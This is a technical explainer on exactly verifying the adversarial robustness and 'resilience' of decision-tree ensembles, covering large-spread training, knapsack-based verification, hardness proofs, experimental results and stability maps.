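Their algorithm therefore moves thresholds as well. It trains up to six times as many trees as it needs, then repeatedly picks the tree with the fewest clashing features and pushes the clashing thresholds apart by random amounts. It adds the tree once no clash remains, or discards it after a set number of attempts. To make large ensembles easier to build, the developer can first divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the ensemble on each group.

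On the MNIST digits 2 and 6, with 101 trees and k = 0.015, the ordinary and large-spread forests were both 99% accurate. The large-spread forest was robust on 94% of the test images, and the ordinary one on at most 72%. Verifying the large-spread forest took 129 seconds. The abstract-interpretation tool silva ran for 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided, with a limit of one minute per image. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided.

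The restriction lowered accuracy more on other datasets. On REWEMA, a malware dataset, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% at the largest k. On Webspam, a set of spam and ordinary web pages, it fell from 94% to 85%, and training took about half an hour.

### When the trees add scores

Calzavara and colleagues extended the idea to boosted ensembles in a February 2024 preprint, with the final version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Boosting is harder to handle because the tree that takes the smallest change to attack is no longer always the best choice, since that change may hardly move the total score while a larger one may move it a lot.

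They measure the benefit to the attacker by the adversarial gain of a leaf, which is how far the total score moves towards the wrong class when the instance lands in that leaf instead of its original one. The gain is the old leaf's score minus the new leaf's score if the correct label is +1, and the new score minus the old one if it is −1. In the example the correct label is +1, so the gains are the drops in the last column of the table.

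The search for the best attack then becomes an optimisation problem. For each leaf j of tree i that the attacker can reach, let G_ij be its gain, δ_ij the smallest change that moves the instance there, and z_ij a variable that is 1 if the attacker chooses the leaf and 0 if not. The problem is to maximise the sum of all z_ij · G_ij, subject to two constraints:

- The combined change, which is the sum of all z_ij · δ_ij, has size at most k in the attacker's norm.
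- For each tree i, at most one z_ij is 1.

Γ denotes the maximum. If the ensemble correctly predicts +1 with a total score of s, it is robust on the instance exactly when s − Γ is still high enough for +1. For a correct prediction of −1, s + Γ must still be low enough for −1.

The mixed-integer program from 2016 also needed constraints to make the comparisons in different trees agree. Here they are unnecessary because the chosen changes cannot conflict. The second constraint is still necessary. Without it, an L1 attacker with a budget of 3 could appear to collect 0.6 and 0.8 from two leaves of tree 2 at once, which would reduce the example's total score from 1.4 to zero and raise a false alarm.

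The problem is easy for an L-infinity attacker because each feature has its own allowance, so an attack on one tree leaves the full allowance for the others. The verifier takes the reachable leaf with the highest gain in each tree and adds up the gains. In the example, the gains total 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.5, which lowers the score from 1.4 to −1.1, so the ensemble is not robust. The altered input (10, 4, 7) produces this score.

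The running time is linear in the number of nodes. Adding up each tree's worst score gives only a crude bound for ordinary ensembles, but the bound is exact for ensembles with a large spread.

### Attackers who share one budget across features

An L1 attacker who makes a change of 3 to attack tree 1 has reached the limit and cannot attack the other two. Choosing which trees to attack is then a version of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pick the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each tree is an item, with the gain as its value and the size of the change as its weight.

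The verifier solves it with a table. Each row adds one more tree, and each entry is the highest gain available for that budget:

| Trees considered | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Trees 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

For the last entry, the attacker can leave tree 3 alone and gain 1.0, or spend 2 on tree 3 to gain 0.7 and the remaining 1 on tree 2 to gain 0.6. The second option gains more, so Γ is 1.3. The total score falls to 0.1, which is still positive, so the boosted ensemble is robust against the L1 attacker. Under majority voting, the same attack would have succeeded by two trees to one.

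The table needs a column for every unit of budget, so one more digit in the budget means about ten times as much work (pseudo-polynomial time). Distances in real data are rarely whole numbers, so the verifier first multiplies them by a power of ten, and every extra decimal place adds to the work. To save time, it can round the distances down and the budget up. The result is still sound but may include false alarms.

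Calzavara and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time method exists for L1 attackers unless every NP-complete problem has one. Their proof starts from subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 6, for example, each gets its own tree and feature. The tree for 5 gives a score of 5 if its feature is above 5, and 0 otherwise. Every feature starts at 0.25, and the attacker wins by raising the total score to the target with an L1 budget equal to the target.

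If the target is 8, the attacker can raise the features for 3 and 5, which takes a perturbation of just over 7.5 and scores 8. If the target is 7, that perturbation is too large and raising only the feature for 6 scores too little, so no attack works. An attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. The trees in this construction share no features, so widening the spread would not help.

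The theorem also covers L0 attackers, but seems too strong for them. L0 distance counts the features changed, which can never exceed the number of features the ensemble tests. The table needs no more columns than that, so its size is polynomial in the size of the ensemble. The L0 proof represents a number s by a chain of s comparisons, so a 30-digit number would need at least 10^29 of them. A reduction has to be short to prove hardness, and this one is short only if the trees have some compressed description. For ensembles stored in the usual way, L0 verification looks polynomial too.

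### Building the spread into LightGBM

The boosted version has a simpler training algorithm than the voting one. Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, to record every threshold it uses. When it builds a new tree, it skips any threshold within 2k of one for the same feature in an earlier tree. No threshold has to be moved afterwards, and each new tree can still use the remaining thresholds to correct the errors of earlier trees.

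Those limits tighten as the ensemble grows. For example, if a feature runs from 0 to 1 and k is 0.03, at most 17 trees can use it. Early trees use up the most useful thresholds, and eventually the library may have no permitted splits left and stop adding trees.

### Accuracy, robustness and verification time

The main experiments used three two-class datasets: T-shirts versus dresses from Fashion-MNIST (13,866 images), 2 versus 6 from MNIST (14,000 images), and Webspam (350,000 pages with 254 features). On each, Calzavara and colleagues tuned ordinary and large-spread LightGBM models for accuracy, with up to 500 trees. They checked the large-spread models with their own verifier, CARVE-GBM. For the ordinary models, they used silva against L-infinity attackers and the 2016 mixed-integer program against other attackers, with a limit of ten seconds per instance.

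The table shows the strongest attacker of each kind. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the large-spread model second, with a margin for undecided instances. The times are for 500 instances and come from a separate test in which both models were the same size.

| Dataset | Attacker | Accuracy | Robustness | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L-infinity, 0.015 | 97% / 97% | 68 ± 21% / 88% | 3,448 s / 4 s |
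| Fashion-MNIST | L0, 3 features | 97% / 96% | 86% / 85% | 23 s / 1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 97% / 96% | 72% / 66% | 39 s / 4 s |
| MNIST | L-infinity, 0.03 | 99% / 99% | 85 ± 10% / 97% | 3 s / 3 s |
| MNIST | L0, 3 features | 99% / 99% | 44 ± 21% / 96% | 23 s / 1 s |
| MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 99% / 99% | 84 ± 4% / 84% | 46 s / 4 s |
| Webspam | L-infinity, 0.0008 | 99% / 99% | 79 ± 18% / 96% | 2,142 s / 4 s |
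| Webspam | L0, 3 features | 99% / 96% | unknown / 79% | 902 s / 2 s |
| Webspam | L1, 0.004 | 99% / 96% | unknown / 89% | 424 s / 5 s |

The boosted ensembles lost much less accuracy than the voting ensembles. On Webspam, with 101 trees and k = 0.0006, the large-spread voting ensemble was 85% accurate and the boosted one was 97% accurate.

The evidence that a large spread makes a model more robust is weaker. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary model's robustness against the L-infinity attacker could be as high as 89%, so the large-spread model's 88% may be no improvement. The clearest gain is on MNIST against the L0 attacker, where the ordinary model reaches 65% at best and the large-spread model reaches 96%. Against the L1 attacker on Fashion-MNIST, the restriction made the model less robust. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of the large-spread models. They present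 robustness as a by-product, since they aimed to train models whose robustness can be established exactly, and they achieved that in every case they report.

Exact verification takes only seconds, so it is also practical to verify every candidate model during tuning. Calzavara and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, to keep the comparison fair. A developer who selected models for robustness could probably improve on the results in the table.

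The speed-ups are large but uneven. On MNIST, silva was as fast as CARVE-GBM against the strongest L-infinity attacker and faster against the weakest, taking 1 second while CARVE-GBM took 13. The researchers had no clear explanation for this. They did not test Veritas, the search-based verifier from 2021, so CARVE-GBM's advantage over the best general-purpose tool remains unknown.

Part of the time saved on Webspam probably comes from the large-spread model's smaller size. The mixed-integer program ran out of time on more than 90% of instances when it checked the tuned ordinary model against L0 attackers, but it averaged less than two seconds per instance on an ordinary model as small as the large-spread one.

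The same paper tests two models on Twitter data, one for spam accounts and another for spam links. It checks three properties that limit how far an attacker can move the score, for instance by changing a feature that is easy to fake. Large-spread models satisfied all three on every test instance, and no check took longer than 12 seconds, even with 63,401 links. Their accuracy was at most two points lower than that of ordinary models.

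Some of those limits are loose, however. One lets any change to an account's number of daily tweets move the score by up to 8, so a model can satisfy it and still change its classification of an account. LightGBM converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, so a move from −4 to 4 raises the estimated probability of spam from about 2% to 98%.

### Choosing k before training

The developer has to choose k before training, because it determines which thresholds the trees may use. The finished ensemble can also be verified exactly for any smaller k, since its thresholds are farther apart than a smaller k requires. For a larger k, exactness is no longer guaranteed. Adding up the worst leaves is still sound against an L-infinity attacker, but it can raise false alarms again, and an exact answer may require a general verifier or a new model. Choosing a very large k as a precaution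 would leave fewer thresholds to train with.

Gerlach and colleagues observed that researchers had generally picked such radii arbitrarily, and they automated the choice, aiming for the 10% success rate against an ordinary random forest. The radii ranged from 0.00015 for card fraud to 0.06 for credit records. They also found that a forest with far fewer trees often gives a similar radius, so the search can take much less computation.

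This makes different datasets comparable, but it measures how fragile a forest is, which does not affect what a fraudster can do. The large-spread experiments have a similar weakness. Calzavara and colleagues chose smaller values of k for Webspam partly because models trained on it are too fragile for larger ones. A company defending against a real attacker would have to start from what that attacker can change, and might need a much larger spread than those in the table.

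There is also little independent evidence. In 2025 Gerlach and colleagues wrote that nobody had designed a training method to keep verification time low, although the first paper on large-spread ensembles had appeared in 2023. They tested no method that enforces a large spread, so their measurements neither support nor contradict the results above.

The published experiments cover only two-class problems, as the symposium's reviewers noted, and report robustness only at test instances. A developer who also wants to check resilience has to allow for the distance to neighbouring instances, and so needs a wider spread from the start.

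## Why a robustness score can mislead, and the definition of resilience

Developers compute a robustness score on a test set, which is only a sample of the kind of instances the classifier will receive in use. A proof of robustness on x covers everything an attacker can turn x into, but it gives no guarantee about a nearby instance z that could have been in the test set instead. Calzavara and colleagues introduced resilience to extend the guarantee to such instances.

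*Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) had already raised a similar problem with scores that average the distance from each example in a dataset to its nearest attack. The average is lower when more of the examples lie near the border between two classes, so a difference between two classifiers' scores may reflect the sample more than the classifiers.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drawing of the two-feature tree from earlier. They assume an L1 attacker with a budget of 0.75, which makes the tree unstable in a strip along every border between a +1 rectangle and a −1 rectangle. Well to the left of x1 = 10, for example, the strip runs from just above x2 = 4.25 up to x2 = 5.75. The drawing shows two test sets of ten instances that lie close to each other. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both sets, but its robustness is 0.7 on one and 0.4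 on the other, because more instances of the second set fall inside the strips.

A small move is enough to cause this. At (5, 6), the attacker can lower x2 only to 5.25, so the prediction stays at −1. At (5, 5.6), the attacker can lower it to 4.85, which changes the prediction to +1.

### A hundred nearby test sets

The designer of a drawing can make the gap as large as they like, so Calzavara and colleagues also looked for it in real data. They used four datasets, with all features scaled from 0 to 1, and trained ensembles of seven trees on each. Some were ordinary random forests, and others came from TREANT, an algorithm that trains trees to resist attacks. The attacker could change one feature by an amount fixed for each dataset.

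They then made 100 new test sets by replacing every test instance with a random point within a distance ε of it in every feature, and used an exact verifier to measure robustness on each new set. The table shows the results for the largest ε they tried on each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack size | ε | Model | Robustness, original set | Robustness, new sets | Accuracy, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
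| Diabetes | 0.03 | 0.04 | ordinary | 0.649 | 0.630–0.701 | 0.688–0.727 |
| Diabetes | 0.03 | 0.04 | TREANT | 0.714 | 0.675–0.734 | 0.708–0.747 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.07 | 0.04 | ordinary | 0.686 | 0.650–0.686 | 0.768–0.775 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.07 | 0.04 | TREANT | 0.714 | 0.703–0.723 | 0.752–0.761 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.15 | 0.08 | ordinary | 0.926 | 0.904–0.963 | 0.933–0.970 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.15 | 0.08 | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.904–0.956 | 0.926–0.956 |
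| Sensorless | 0.20 | 0.06 | ordinary | 0.985 | 0.975–0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sensorless | 0.20 | 0.06 | TREANT | 0.999 | 0.962–0.999 | 0.990–1.000 |

Robustness varied by up to about 0.07 and accuracy by at most 0.04. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that robustness is generally more sensitive than accuracy to small amounts of noise. But they kept only the new test sets where accuracy was roughly unchanged, to make sure the sets still represented the same kind of data. This filter limited how much accuracy could vary, so the comparison is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the figures suggest.

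The widest range also comes from a fairly large neighbourhood. On Diabetes, the resampling moved all eight features by up to 0.04, while the attacker could move only one of them by 0.03. With ε at 0.01, the ordinary forest's robustness ranged only from 0.643 to 0.662.

Ordinary sampling error also affects the score. The Diabetes test set has about 154 instances, so a range of 0.07 amounts to 11 of them. On a set of that size, a robustness score near 0.65 has a margin of error of about ±0.075 at the 95% level. Drawing entirely new patients could therefore move the score more than swapping each patient for a close neighbour did. A larger test set would reduce this error.

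Cod-RNA has about 11,900 test instances, and the same margin is below 0.01. The ordinary forest's score still fell from 0.686 to as low as 0.650, and it was no higher on any new set than on the original. The added noise seems a more likely cause than chance in sampling. It blurs the data in a way that a fresh sample from the same source would not.

Calzavara and colleagues have a good reply on one point, which is that random neighbours are rarely the worst ones. So 100 random sets probably understate how far robustness can fall on a nearby set, and a verifier has to cover every neighbour to find the lowest value.

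### The definition

Let f(x) be the correct label of x and g(x) the classifier's prediction. The neighbourhood N(x) contains x and the inputs close to it that the sampling could have produced instead. The classifier g is resilient on x if both of these hold:

- g is robust on x, which means that g(x) = f(x) and g(w) = g(x) for every w in A(x).
- g is stable on every z in N(x), which means that g(w) = g(z) for every w in A(z).

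The second condition does not mention correct labels because nobody knows them for instances outside the test set.

The resilience score is the share of test instances on which the classifier is resilient. A classifier that is resilient on an instance is also robust there, so on any test set

resilience ≤ robustness ≤ accuracy.

In the drawn example, with a neighbourhood of 0.5 in each feature, resilience is 0.4 on both test sets, the same as the robustness on the unlucky one.

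The same tree can be robust on an instance without being resilient on it. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by up to 1, and the instance (8, 6.2) has the correct label −1. The attacker can lower x2 to 5.2, which is still above the threshold of 5, or raise x1 to 9, which is still below 10. The prediction stays at −1, so the tree is robust on this instance. But with a neighbourhood of 0.3, (8, 5.9) is a neighbour. From that point the attacker can lower x2 to 4.9 and change the prediction to +1, so the tree is not resilient on (8, 6.2).

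The classifier is resilient on (8, 6.4), whose neighbours all have x2 of at least 6.1. But (8, 6.4) and (8, 6.2) are neighbours, and a test set could contain either one. A resilience score can therefore also change when someone swaps a test instance for a neighbour.

### Resilience as robustness against a stronger attacker

Traditional robustness verifiers already handle the attacker set A(x), which usually contains infinitely many inputs. Calzavara and colleagues nonetheless write that these verifiers "cannot be readily applied to prove resilience", because a verifier takes a single instance and the neighbourhood N(x) contains infinitely many. The definitions are enough to work out when the same verifiers can also handle N(x).

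Let B(x) be the set of all inputs reachable from x by moving to a neighbour and then attacking it. Suppose g is correct on x and gives the same prediction everywhere in B(x). For every neighbour z, all of A(z) lies in B(x), so no attack on z changes the prediction. Since x counts as its own neighbour, no attack on x changes it either, so g is resilient on x. This holds for any neighbourhood and any attacker.

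The converse requires N(x) to be a box and the attacker to be able to make any sufficiently small change to each feature that varies inside it. Suppose g is resilient on x, and let z be any neighbour of x. We can move from x to z without leaving the box by changing one feature at a time, in steps small enough for the attacker to make. Each step is an attack on an instance where g is stable, so the prediction never changes, and z gets the same prediction as x. Since g is stable on z, everything in A(z) gets that prediction too. This holds for every neighbour z, so g is constant on B(x).

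Under these two conditions, a classifier is resilient on x exactly when it predicts x correctly and gives the same prediction everywhere in B(x). This is ordinary robustness against a stronger attacker, whose attacker set is B(x).

In the simplest case, the neighbourhood is an L-infinity ball of radius e, and the attacker can change each feature by up to d. A feature can then shift by up to e + d in total, and any shift within that limit splits into one move of up to e and another of up to d. B(x) is therefore the L-infinity ball of radius e + d, and resilience is robustness at that radius. Any L-infinity verifier can check resilience if the user sets the radius to e + d.

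If the clique method of Chen and colleagues certifies that no attack exists within 0.05 of a correctly classified instance, the ensemble is resilient at that instance for every pair of e and d that adds up to at most 0.05, such as e = 0.01 and d = 0.04, or e = 0.02 and d = 0.03.

The equivalence also casts doubt on one advantage that Calzavara and colleagues claim for resilience, that it depends much less on the test set than robustness does. With L-infinity balls, a resilience score is a robustness score at a larger radius, and there is no general reason for it to vary less between test sets. The real advantage of resilience is that it gives a lower bound on robustness. If a classifier is resilient on 60% of a test set, and neighbours share the correct label of the instances they replace, then its robustness is at least 60% on every test set made by replacing instances with neighbours.

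The experiments above used an L-infinity neighbourhood and an attacker who changes one feature, and this setup also satisfies both conditions. B(x) is then a union of boxes, one for each feature. In each box, the corresponding feature may move by up to e + d and every other feature by up to e. All the boxes contain x, so the prediction is constant on B(x) exactly when it is constant on each box. Checking every box takes eight checks per instance on Diabetes and 48 on Sensorless. If the attacker could change any five of the 48 features, there would be about 1.7 million boxes to check. A mixed-integer program that lets the solver choose the attacked features would suit that case better.

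Existing tools accept boxes unrelated to an attacker. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) uses Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, silva, to check whether a model treats similar individuals alike, which means checking its stability over a region of similar people. VoTE, the tool in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), checks properties over regions of the input space instead of individual points. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of sideways ground movement, a boosted ensemble is written as a logical formula, and a solver either proves a property over the whole permitted range of inputs or finds a counterexample.

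The claim that ordinary verifiers do not readily apply is therefore too strong for box-shaped neighbourhoods and attackers who can change every varying feature. The benefit of Calzavara and colleagues' method is instead that it maps where the classifier is stable once, then uses that map for every test instance.

For a new ensemble, the developer can also make the check fast by training a large-spread model. If the spread is above 2(e + d), rather than only above 2d, the polynomial-time L-infinity check by Calzavara and colleagues also verifies resilience. With the wider spread, fewer trees can use the same feature. In the earlier example with an attack radius of 0.03, adding a neighbourhood of 0.01 reduces the maximum from 17 trees to 13.

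### Features that the attacker cannot change

The walk from x to z fails if the attacker cannot change some feature that varies in the neighbourhood, as with the locked features in Zaro's intrusion detectors.

In the example tree, suppose the attacker can change x2 by up to 1 but cannot change x1. The instance (9.9, 6.5) has the correct label −1, and its neighbourhood extends 0.3 in each direction along both features. Its neighbours have x1 between 9.6 and 10.2 and x2 between 6.2 and 6.8, so after an attack x2 lies between 5.2 and 7.8.

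- If x1 is at most 10, the tree predicts −1 throughout, because x2 stays above 5.
- If x1 is above 10, the tree predicts +1 throughout, because x2 stays below 8.

No attack changes the prediction for any neighbour, and the tree classifies (9.9, 6.5) correctly, so it is resilient there. But B(x) contains inputs with both predictions, so a verifier that checks whether the prediction is constant on B(x) will raise an alarm that is false under the published definition. The check is still sound in such cases but no longer complete.

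A developer may want that alarm anyway, because if the correct label of the neighbour (10.1, 6.5) is also −1, the tree misclassifies it without any attack. A test set containing only (9.9, 6.5) would then have a resilience score of 1, even though a test set containing only its neighbour would have a robustness score of 0. So when some features are locked, a resilience score is not a lower bound on robustness for nearby test sets, although Calzavara and colleagues introduced resilience to extend robustness guarantees to those sets.

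The check on B(x) is a stricter requirement that can be used to get a lower bound. To apply the published definition exactly, one can give a solver two copies of the ensemble, one for a neighbour and one for an attacked version of that neighbour, and require the locked features to be equal in both. The classifier is stable throughout the neighbourhood if the solver proves that the two copies can never give different predictions. This program is about twice as large as one for ordinary robustness, so it may take much longer to solve.

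### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

Calzavara and colleagues set ε by hand for each experiment and give no rule for choosing it. The choice has a large effect, because a bigger neighbourhood can only lower the score. With L-infinity balls, an attack radius of 0.03 with a neighbourhood of 0.01 gives the same score as an attack radius of 0.04 with no neighbourhood, so a sceptic could ask for robustness at several radii instead.

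The best reply is probably that the attack radius should be based on what an attacker can do, and the size of the neighbourhood on how much instances vary without an attack. If two measurements of the same tissue sample typically differ by 0.01 in some feature, then 0.01 is a defensible width for that feature. The widths can differ between features, since the derivation above only requires the neighbourhood to be a box.

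Labelled data can at least show when the combined radius is too large. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that if the radius is too small, the attacker has no effect, and if it is too large, no model can beat one that always predicts the most common class.

Finding the useful range starts with linking any two instances that have different labels and overlapping attacker sets. No classifier can be robust on both, because it would have to give the shared inputs two different labels. A standard matching algorithm then finds the largest set of linked pairs in which no instance appears twice. Every classifier must fail on at least one instance from each of these pairs, which gives an upper limit on any classifier's robustness.

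Suppose three instances with a single feature lie at 1, 2 and 2.5, with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the radius is 0.6. The instance at 2 overlaps with both of the others but can be paired with only one of them. Every classifier must fail on at least one instance in that pair. Always predicting +1 fails only on the instance at 2, so it achieves the minimum of one failure.

Vos and Verwer found that a radius of 0.1 left the limit unchanged for a cylinder-printing dataset, but that no classifier could beat a constant one on a blood-transfusion dataset at that radius. The same calculation works for resilience with L-infinity balls if the radius is e + d. The calculation can rule out a neighbourhood that is too large, but a smaller one may still be unrealistic.

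Distances between classes provide a similar check. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured them in several image datasets. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the closest training images with different labels were 0.094 apart after three faulty examples were removed. Balls around differently labelled images don't overlap if their radius is below half that distance, 0.047. Subtracting the usual attack radius of 0.031 leaves about 0.016 for a neighbourhood.

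Class distances have been less useful for choosing a radius to train with. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the radius with the best overall accuracy on two-dimensional data was about twice the one derived from class distances, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was less than a fifth of the derived one. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes choosing the radius by how quickly the data thins out towards the border between classes. That makes sense in theory, but the developer has to estimate the density where there are fewest examples.

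### When the correct answer really changes

Stability is desirable only where the correct answer stays the same, as it does under many attacks. An applicant who forges a grade has not become a better student, so the right decision is still the one for the real grade. But a neighbour is another honest instance, and near a real boundary between classes its correct label may be different.

If the attacker can change every feature that varies, even a perfect classifier cannot be resilient on an instance x whose neighbourhood crosses a real boundary. The definition of resilience requires only stability on neighbours and does not explicitly require them to share the prediction for x. But the walk argument shows that, under this attacker, stability throughout the box forces the same prediction across all of it.

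Theorists have studied the same conflict for robustness. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions, which compare the prediction on an altered input with the prediction on the original, the correct label of the original, or the correct label of the altered input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows that the choice matters even for very simple problems. Suppose the correct label depends on whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the correct label, so a perfect classifier is robust on no instance if robustness means keeping the original label, but on every instance if it means giving each altered input its own correct label.

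*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker can reach the whole input space. A constant classifier is then the best one if altered inputs are expected to keep their original labels. Comparing the prediction for each altered input with that input's own correct label avoids this problem, but it requires correct labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. Verifiers for trees check whether the prediction stays constant because this requires only the model and the labelled test set.

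A proof that a prediction will not change can even certify errors. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a neural network for handwritten digits with a certified robustness of 87% against L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. They altered images within that limit so that people would see a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm, but on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but it was based on the assumption that changes of this size leave the correct digit unchanged. These percentages do not carry over to tree ensembles, because the radius was very large and people cannot judge the correct label of tabular data as easily.

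In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a verifier on a published boosted ensemble trained on the ijcnn1 dataset, searching the neighbourhoods of 2,200 random test instances. It found 258 places where a small change altered the prediction. In 35 of them, nearby training instances also had different labels, so a change of prediction was expected. In 137, the nearby training instances all had the same label, which suggests a fault in the model. The remaining 86 had too few training instances nearby to judge. About one in five of the apparent failures that could be judged may therefore have been a real boundary between classes. A wider neighbourhood would include more training instances but would also cross more real boundaries.

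## Computing where a tree ensemble is stable

A robustness verifier examines each instance separately. Calzavara and colleagues instead analyse the trees and the attacker without a test set. Their "data-independent stability analysis" returns a list of boxes that together contain every input on which an attack could change the prediction, so the classifier is stable everywhere outside them. A developer computes the list once and can then check any number of instances and neighbourhoods against it.

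### Following attacks down a single tree

The analysis handles infinitely many attacks by grouping them into symbolic attacks. A symbolic attack consists of a box of original inputs, a box of altered inputs, and the amount of the budget the attacker has used. When that amount is 0, the two boxes are the same.

The two-feature tree from earlier compares x1 with 10, and then compares x2 with 5 on the left or with 8 on the right. Suppose the attacker can change one feature by up to 1, so changing either feature has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1. The algorithm works down from the root and gives each node a list of the symbolic attacks that can bring an instance there. Every instance passes through the root, so the root's list has a single entry, the whole plane at cost 0. The table shows three of these lists.

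| Node | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left comparison (x2 with 5) | x1 ≤ 10 | the same | 0 |
| | 10 < x1 ≤ 11 | 9 < x1 ≤ 10 | 1 |
| Left +1 leaf | x1 ≤ 10, x2 ≤ 5 | the same | 0 |
| | x1 ≤ 10, 5 < x2 ≤ 6 | x1 ≤ 10, 4 < x2 ≤ 5 | 1 |
| | 10 < x1 ≤ 11, x2 ≤ 5 | 9 < x1 ≤ 10, x2 ≤ 5 | 1 |
| Right +1 leaf | x1 > 10, x2 ≤ 8 | the same | 0 |
| | x1 > 10, 8 < x2 ≤ 9 | x1 > 10, 7 < x2 ≤ 8 | 1 |
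| | 9 < x1 ≤ 10, x2 ≤ 8 | 10 < x1 ≤ 11, x2 ≤ 8 | 1 |

The instance (10.5, 5.5) could reach the left +1 leaf only if the attacker lowered both features. That would exceed the budget, so the leaf's list has no entry for the instance.

At a node that compares feature f with a threshold v, the algorithm builds the left child's list by taking each entry in the node's own list and applying two rules:

- If the altered box contains values of f up to v, pass the entry on without the higher values. If the attacker has not changed f, cut the original box in the same way. If the attacker has changed f, keep every original value from which a permitted shift can still reach v.
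- If the attacker has not changed f and can afford to, add a new entry for the original values just above v that a permitted shift can bring down to v. Add the cost of f to the entry's cost.

The rules for the right child are the mirror image. The last part of the first rule does not apply in this tree, because no path tests the same feature twice. If the left side also compared x1 with 9.5, an attacker who had lowered x1 past 10 could get past 9.5 with the same change, but only if x1 was originally at most 10.5.

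Once every leaf has its list, the algorithm compares leaves with different labels. The tree is unstable on an instance if an attack can move it from one leaf to another with a different label. Without an attack, the left −1 leaf receives the inputs with x1 ≤ 10 and x2 > 5. The last row of the table contains inputs that the attacker can push into the right +1 leaf by raising x1. These sets overlap where 9 < x1 ≤ 10 and 5 < x2 ≤ 8, so the tree is unstable in that box.

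All such comparisons together give six boxes, which combine into the following map:

| x1 | The tree is unstable when |
|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 9 | 4 < x2 ≤ 6 |
| 9 < x1 ≤ 10 | 4 < x2 ≤ 8 |
| 10 < x1 ≤ 11 | 5 < x2 ≤ 9 |
| x1 > 11 | 7 < x2 ≤ 9 |

The map agrees with the earlier results for this attacker. The tree is unstable on (8, 6), which lies inside the mapped area, and stable on (12, 7) and (9.5, 8.5), which lie outside it.

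Calzavara and colleagues proved that the analysis of a single tree is sound, meaning that whenever an attack changes the tree's prediction, some symbolic attack in the output has the original input in its first box and the altered input in its second. The proof goes down the tree one level at a time. At each threshold, the altered input either was already on its final side before the attack or crossed over, and the two rules cover both cases. The leaf that the original input reaches therefore has a cost-0 entry containing it, and the leaf that the altered input reaches has an entry with a higher cost containing the pair of original and altered inputs. Comparing the leaves then finds the overlap between these entries.

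They also conjecture, without proving it, that every box in the output contains at least one real attack. Their experiments suggest that the analysis loses very little on single trees. For all 24 trees they tested, the robustness score computed from the boxes equalled the exact score to three decimal places.

### Pooling the trees

An attack can change the majority vote only if it changes the vote of at least one tree. The symbolic attacks found for the separate trees therefore cover every successful attack on the ensemble, and the ensemble algorithm starts by pooling them as candidates. Many of these candidates leave the majority vote unchanged, because the other trees outvote the one that changes.

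To find the harmless ones, the algorithm works out how the ensemble can vote on each of a candidate's two boxes. A tree's vote on a box is certain if every leaf that the box reaches has the same label. If more than half of the trees are certain of the same label, the ensemble predicts that label throughout the box. Otherwise the algorithm treats both labels as possible. It then does one of three things:

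- It discards the candidate if the ensemble is certain of the same label on both boxes.
- It keeps the candidate as unstable if the ensemble is certain of different labels on the two boxes.
- It splits the candidate into smaller ones if either box is still undecided, and examines those in the next round.

When a split's threshold v lies inside the original box, the algorithm cuts the box at v and at the two values from which the largest permitted shift just reaches v. For each piece, it shrinks the altered box to the values that a permitted shift can reach from that piece.

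Three small trees illustrate all of this, with the same attacker as before:

- Tree 1 predicts +1 when x1 is at most 10, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 predicts +1 when x2 is at most 5, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 predicts +1 when x2 is at most 8, and −1 otherwise.

Each tree contributes two candidates, one for each direction across its threshold. One of tree 1's candidates covers the attacks that raise x1 from between 9 and 10 to between 10 and 11, for any value of x2. The votes of trees 2 and 3 are both uncertain on this box because it spans all values of x2, so the algorithm splits it at the thresholds for x2. The table shows the resulting pieces, with the three trees' votes in order and a question mark for an uncertain vote.

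| Original x2 | Votes before | Altered x2 | Votes after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | + + + | up to 5 | − + + | discard |
| 4 to 5 | + + + | 3 to 6 | − ? + | undecided |
| 5 to 6 | + − + | 4 to 7 | − ? + | undecided |
| 6 to 7 | + − + | 5 to 8 | − − + | keep |
| 7 to 8 | + − + | 6 to 9 | − − ? | keep |
| 8 to 9 | + − − | 7 to 10 | − − ? | discard |
| above 9 | + − − | above 8 | − − − | discard |

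The ensemble is unstable on inputs in the 8-to-9 row because the attacker can lower x2 past 8 without changing x1. The discard is still safe because one of tree 3's candidates covers that attack.

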